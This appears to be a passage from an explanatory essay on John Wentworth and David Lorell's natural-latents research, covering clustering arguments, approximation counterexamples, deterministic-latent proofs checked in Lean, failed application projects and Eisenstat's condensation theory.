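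### Is the definition of "dog" circular?

The word-learning argument looks circular because it defines dogs by the information you can get from typical samples of dogs. Wentworth and Lorell reply that clustering programs work despite the same circularity. A standard program starts with a guess at each cluster's properties, assigns every item to the cluster that fits it best, recalculates the properties from the assignments, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

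Suppose six animals weigh 3, 4, 6, 28, 30 and 32 kg, and the program starts with the poor guess that the two clusters have average weights of 3 and 6 kg. It assigns the 3 and 4 kg animals to the first cluster and the rest to the second, which changes the averages to 3.5 and 24. The 6 kg animal now fits the first cluster better, so the program moves it, and the averages become 4.3 and 30. Further rounds change nothing. The program has separated the small animals from the large ones without anyone defining either group.

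A different starting guess can lead to a different answer, but Wentworth and Lorell say there are usually only a few possible answers and most clusters match between runs. They expect natural abstractions to behave the same way. Different minds might choose different concepts, but from a limited set that the environment provides.

A commenter objected that clustering just replaces the choice of objects with a choice of properties, because you must already understand dogs to know that genome, fur and bark are the properties to cluster animals by.

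Wentworth answered that a circular definition is empty only if its two halves are the same statement. The equations x = 2y and y = x/2 are equivalent, so they have infinitely many solutions, but x = 2y and y = x − 3 have only one, x = 6 and y = 3. In clustering, the rule for assigning items differs from the rule for calculating properties, so together they narrow the possible answers to a few. Wentworth agreed that the choice of properties is a separate problem from the circularity, but hoped it wouldn't matter much, since you find the same cluster of dogs whether you use their genomes or their faces, fur and barks.

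That is true of dogs if you choose a typical variety of properties, but deciding what counts as typical is also a choice. If you recorded where each pet was at every minute of yesterday, you would have 1,440 properties that sort the pets by household rather than by species.

In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell try to build the properties from something more basic. Wentworth is generally willing to assume that minds agree about what is near what in space and time. From this, he and Lorell sketch how a mind could pick out the shape and path of a teacup, much as in the chair example. "Teacup" would then refer to a cluster of similar shapes, and "free fall" to a cluster of similar paths. But to cluster shapes, a mind has to compare them by some set of properties, which Wentworth and Lorell don't specify. They say this is probably the biggest gap in the model.

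The same commenter also thought that usefulness might define abstractions better than prediction does. You can predict the position of a whole gear from the position of one tooth, and you can turn the whole gear by pushing on one tooth. These facts are related, but people want gears because of the second. Likewise, many different sounds count as the word "stop", but the word is useful because other people react to it.

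If that's right, translation could fail in one direction. A mind might keep only the portion of a natural latent that serves its own purposes. You can still work out this portion from either part, so the full latent contains it, and someone who has the full latent can understand the mind's concept. But the portion doesn't make the parts independent, so the mind may not be able to reconstruct the full latent. An AI with narrow goals might therefore have concepts that humans can understand but lack some human concepts.

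### Laws and other social constructs

People often object to the natural abstraction hypothesis by pointing to social constructs such as laws. Humans choose their laws, whereas natural abstractions are supposed to come from the environment.

Wentworth and Lorell answer with an example about vehicles. If you plot vehicles by their features, minivans form one cluster and pickup trucks another. Manufacturers could change the clusters by building enough vehicles that fall between the two, but nobody can change them just by deciding to look at the same vehicles differently.

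Laws work the same way. They are a redund over a country's people, so a natural latent over those people, if one exists, must include them. An alien observing the country might persuade people to adopt different laws, but that would change many people's behaviour, not just the alien's way of seeing them.

This is a good reply to the claim that social constructs are arbitrary, but it's less clear whether the alien would have the concept of a law. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the alien organises its model around natural latents, which is what their other arguments were meant to support. The alien would also learn the laws as people follow and enforce them, so it might conclude that a speed limit is somewhat higher than the one on the sign. And a latent that includes the laws also includes everything else these people have in common, from their language to their number of fingers, and the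 argument doesn't show that the alien would separate the laws from the rest.

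## How far the programme had got, and what later work changed

By March 2024 Wentworth and Lorell had a definition of natural latents, and theorems that held even when the definition was met only approximately. They couldn't yet find natural latents in data without guessing them first, and they had no working application. Later work strengthened some of the theorems and showed the limits of others, but made much less practical progress.

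### Approximation

In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth wrote that natural latents had "basically solved" the problem of approximation. That claim is fair when two minds make the same predictions about a system with few parts, because the errors then simply add up.

It is much less fair when the minds' predictions differ. In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell published a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. In it, a channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵.

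For Alice, the input, which holds a million bits, is a natural latent over the input and output. It satisfies the mediation condition exactly and the redundancy condition to within about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, an empty latent satisfies both conditions equally well.

Yet their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, the programme's usual measure. That is roughly the amount of evidence that would move someone from one view to the other. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to prove that a small divergence guarantees similar natural latents, but this example rules that out.

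One commenter doubted that this was a defect, since a single decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists model an entire brain. Alice and Bob do have very different beliefs about the channel. But the example doesn't show how similar an AI's predictions must be to ours, or by what measure, before we can count on it to share our concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell added a partial fix in July. If both minds construct their latents by a method called resampling, described below, the latents have similar implications for the parts. In the channel example, the latents still differ by about a million bits, but what their values imply about the input and output differs by at most about 100 bits. The bound grows with the number of parts, and Wentworth and Lorell called it "mediocre". It applies only to latents constructed by resampling.

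### Stochastic and deterministic latents

A *stochastic* natural latent may contain random noise. If you add an unrelated coin flip to one, the result still satisfies both conditions, so two minds can have natural latents that each contain noise the other can't reproduce. A *deterministic* natural latent can't contain such noise, because each part alone must approximately determine its value. The redundancy condition changes from I(L; X₂ | X₁) ≈ 0 to H(L | X₁) ≈ 0, where H(L | X₁) is the uncertainty about L that remains once X₁ is known, and likewise with X₁ and X₂ swapped.

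Wentworth and Lorell introduced the deterministic kind in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (July 2024). This kind allows shorter proofs and better bounds, and any two such latents over the same parts approximately determine each other. The drawback is that minds are usually uncertain about their latents. For example, even 500 flips don't determine a coin's exact bias. Wentworth worried that a theory limited to deterministic latents would leave out the realistic cases, unless every stochastic natural latent had a deterministic counterpart that was nearly as good.

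This is easy to prove in the exact case. We can list every possible pair of values of the two parts and link any two pairs that share a value. The linked pairs form separate blocks, and the value of either part is enough to identify the block. Redundancy means that a latent has the same probabilities throughout a block, so it gives no information about the parts beyond which block they are in. If the latent makes the parts independent, the block label does too. In Alice and Bob's art project, each possible set of green lines is a block.

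Small errors destroy this argument. A few improbable pairs can link all the blocks into one.

### The failed proof and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case in April 2025. In August they announced their own proof, in which the deterministic latent's errors were at most about nine times the stochastic one's. They first resampled the latent from one part, which makes one redundancy condition exact, and argued that the other errors stayed small. They then showed that the best latent of this kind could be simplified into a deterministic one. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result.

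Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the resampling step was invalid, and Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it. The conjecture itself still looked true, because a search for counterexamples always produced a deterministic latent with errors no more than about twice as large.

The September 2025 paper, *Natural Latents*, doesn't depend on the flawed step. Its theorems assume deterministic redundancy from the start, and their proofs use a simple lemma that if X determines Y, then once you know X, Y adds no information about anything else. But when Wentworth and Lorell posted the paper online, they said that the August proof let them use deterministic latents "without sacrificing generality", a claim they had to withdraw.

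In August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof. He had spent about a month getting language models to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof shows that, for any two parts with finitely many possible values and any stochastic latent, there is a deterministic latent whose total error (mediation plus both redundancy errors) is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. Another researcher had already written the conjecture in Lean independently, and confirmed that the proof also settled that version.

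Volunteers, also using language models, soon cut the constant to 698, then 517, 96 and finally below 7. They proved that it must be greater than 2. Another Lean proof covers any number of parts, with a bound that depends on that number.

The size of the constant factor in the error bound matters. Over two sets of 500 coin flips, the coin's exact bias has a total error of 1 bit, half a bit for each redundancy condition. The original theorem therefore guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 1,771 bits. But the two sets share only 3.4 bits, so a latent that never varies and carries no information has an error of 3.4 bits. A factor of 7 would give a bound of 7 bits, which is still worse than 3.4. It would help with larger sets, such as two sets of a million flips, which share 8.9 bits.

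The theorem also limits only the total error. One contributor hoped to show that the deterministic latent could have a mediation error no larger than the stochastic one's. Claude Opus 5, an AI model that a reader had consulted, found a counterexample using a random bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. A stochastic latent can reveal the first bit 1% of the time and otherwise stay blank, which removes 1% of the dependence with a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent can't randomize in this way, and any that removes some of the dependence has redundancy errors of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times as much.

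Still, the new proof helps with translation. The deterministic latent is a redund, so by the central theorem you can approximately recover it from any latent that makes the parts independent. Two minds whose natural latents contain different noise can therefore both approximately recover the same noise-free latent, provided the errors are small. However, one contributor to the improved bounds thought the problem wasn't particularly important to the wider programme. The proof is also so convoluted that Lorell didn't attempt to explain it in prose. He would like a constructive proof, which would show how to build the deterministic latent.

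### Is there always a most informative redund?

The word-learning argument in *The Concepts* relies on the most informative redunds. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a most informative redund always exists, even without a natural latent, and in 2025 they offered another $500 for a proof. The proof had to show that a single redund, whose own errors are at most a small fixed multiple of ε, captures all the information in every redund whose error is at most ε.

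Grisha Pochuev disproved this in 2026. In his counterexample, the first part is a string of n random bits, and the second is a copy that is completely blank with a small probability ε. Each bit of the string is a redund with an error of ε bits, because you can read it from the copy unless the copy is blank. The most informative redund would have to capture all n bits.

Suppose the string has 20 bits and the copy is blank one time in a million. Each bit then has an error of one millionth of a bit. There are two obvious candidates for the most informative redund:

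- The whole string has an error of 20 millionths, because a blank copy hides all 20 bits.
- The copy has an error of about 21 millionths, because the string doesn't reveal whether the copy is blank.

With longer strings and rarer blanks, both errors become as large a multiple of ε as you like. Pochuev proved that no other candidate avoids this. Wentworth judged the counterexample to be worth $300 of the bounty.

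This example alone is a minor problem. An error of 21 millionths of a bit is harmless, and the copy's error shrinks towards zero as blanks get rarer. The example does not rule out a guarantee that lets errors grow slightly faster than ε.

A reader had already sketched a more serious problem. Suppose there are 1,000 independent pairs of bits, the two bits in each pair agree 99% of the time, and one part holds the first bit of every pair while the other part holds the second. Each first bit is a redund with an error of 0.08 bits. But errors from independent pairs add up, so the error of a redund that captures all of them grows with the number of pairs. For the 1,000 first bits together, the error is 81 bits. Real data probably has many imperfect correlations like these.

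The same reader suggested allowing a larger error when a redund holds more shared information. The two parts share 919 bits here, so an error of 81 bits is about 9%. The coin-flip case also required this relative standard. Without a theorem of that sort, the word-learning argument works only where a natural latent exists.

### Finding latents without guessing them

*The Concepts* explains how to check whether a candidate is a natural latent, but not how to find one. Wentworth and Lorell published a general method for finding one, called resampling, in June 2024. Suppose the parts are three sets of 500 flips of the same coin. To replace the first set, you make a noisy estimate of the bias from the other 1,000 flips and generate 500 new flips with that bias. You replace the second and third sets in the same way, using the original flips each time. The 1,500 new flips are the latent. They reveal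 the approximate bias of the original flips and almost nothing else about them.

With three or more parts, if any latent has a mediation error of m and a redundancy error of r, the resampled latent is guaranteed to have a redundancy error of at most 9m + 7r and a mediation error no larger than that. A large error in the resampled latent therefore proves that no very good natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell tried the method on 24 noisy measurements of a single quantity. The redundancy error was 2.139 bits for the quantity itself and 2.131 bits for the resampled latent.

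To use the method, though, you need to choose the parts in advance and know how likely every combination of them is. It also produces imitation data rather than a readable summary. Wentworth and Lorell came to see this kind of search as an unusual use of the theory. They expected that researchers would more often find a promising signal inside a network by any available method, then check whether it is natural.

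### The image editor and fluid mechanics

Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on the image-generator project they had begun by the end of 2023. They tried to build an editor that let users change the natural latents inside the network. If the theory worked, a user could change one meaningful thing, such as the position of a person's head, and the rest of the picture would adjust naturally. They tried the easiest and crudest option at every step, hoping even a failure would be informative.

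The editor didn't work very well, and Wentworth and Lorell learned little from it. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". He said it had about as much success as his earlier experiment on a small network trained on handwritten digits, but he had set a much higher bar this time. The failure is only weak evidence against the theory, because the project's many shortcuts could have caused it. Still, *The Concepts* had no practical success to support it when it came out.

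Later in 2024 they spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. Engineers who simulate a fluid at several scales have to work out by hand which summaries of the small-scale motion matter at larger scales. If natural latents could supply those summaries automatically, simulations could reach the same accuracy with far less computation. This attempt produced nothing notable either, and by the end of the year they were working on another image generator.

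Wentworth prefers image generators to language models because he cares about patterns in the physical world, and pixels have a simpler relation to physical objects than words do. Several readers disagreed. One argued that most current questions about how networks work have similar answers regardless of the training data. That may be true of how a network works internally, but Wentworth wants to know what its concepts refer to, and the choice of data matters more for that question.

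### Choosing the right concept

Even a reliable way to find natural latents wouldn't show which one an AI should aim for, since "good" and "seems good but is actually bad" may both be natural. The commenter who raised this problem thought the outcome might depend on which concept a network represents more strongly, and expected the problem to be much easier for "diamond" than for "human values".

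Some human concepts may not be natural for an AI. A critic commenting on *The Plan − 2025 Update* gave "love" and "humor" as examples that may depend on how human minds are built. Another commenter doubted that you could redirect a mind towards a new goal even after finding the right concept, because values are spread throughout the mind. A third replied that people can easily make plans for goals they don't have, so their planning ability must be fairly separate from their goals. The second commenter accepted this for ten minutes of work on a mathematics problem, but not for fifty years, because the person would keep asking why they were doing it.

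### How Wentworth and his critics judged the progress

At the end of 2024, Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome from AI below 50%. He had largely given up hope that alignment researchers would soon settle on shared foundations and speed up. He thought that he and Lorell had achieved far more than he would have expected in 2020 from two people, but that they needed to be three or four times as productive to be on track. Only the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on the subject, according to an estimate in *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research.

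A year later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he and Lorell wrote that natural latents were arguably "the only rigorous foothold on the core problem to date". They were now mainly looking for the next foothold, and didn't know what it would look like. For a gas, natural latents pick out temperature, pressure and density, but they don't give the law that connects these quantities, or explain how a mind should represent them or how to generate a realistic arrangement of molecules from them. Wentworth and Lorell were also looking for general rules about how networks store patterns, which they understood even less.

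The critic who raised "love" and "humor" saw little progress and thought Wentworth had jumped from a few examples to a general theory. The critic also thought *The Concepts* failed to distinguish objects, such as a particular tree, from kinds, such as trees in general, a distinction that linguists teach in introductory courses. The second sceptic compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy.

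The complaint about objects and kinds is partly right. *The Concepts* treats them differently, since a chair's shape is natural over time while the properties of dogs are natural over sets of dogs. But the definition doesn't explain why people think of one as a thing and the other as a category. Wentworth and Lorell intended natural latents as a building block for richer structures, but had developed few of those by the end of 2025. The critic also admitted that they hadn't followed the research closely since summer 2024.

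### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation provides one such structure. *Condensation*, an introduction from November 2025, describes the theory's goals and methods as similar to Wentworth's. The theory allows a separate latent for each group of parts, instead of a single latent for everything the parts share. For two firs and two acacias, one latent could hold what all four trees share, another what the firs share, and a third what the acacias share. Each tree could also have its own latent for its details.

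To score a model, you choose some of the trees and add up the information in every latent that contributes to them. The total can't be less than the information in the chosen trees. A good condensation stays close to this minimum for every choice of trees, so it can't store facts about acacias in a latent needed to describe firs. If two minds both have perfect condensations of the same observations, then for each group of parts, the group's latent and all the more general latents above it together hold the same information in both minds.

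*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (March 2026) shows how the two theories are related. You can turn any natural latent into a condensation by using it as the top latent, with at most twice the error. Conversely, a condensation gives you a natural latent over any group of parts, though you may need all but one of the parts to recover it. Any single part is enough if the group has almost no smaller subgroups with information of their own. The theorem that two natural latents over the same parts must match is a special case of Eisenstat's.

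Condensation therefore extends natural latents more than it competes with them, and it handles the problem of firs and acacias better. But a perfect condensation still requires each part alone to reveal every latent above it. Coin flips and three-legged dogs also make this requirement hard to meet, as does information that exists only in combinations of parts.
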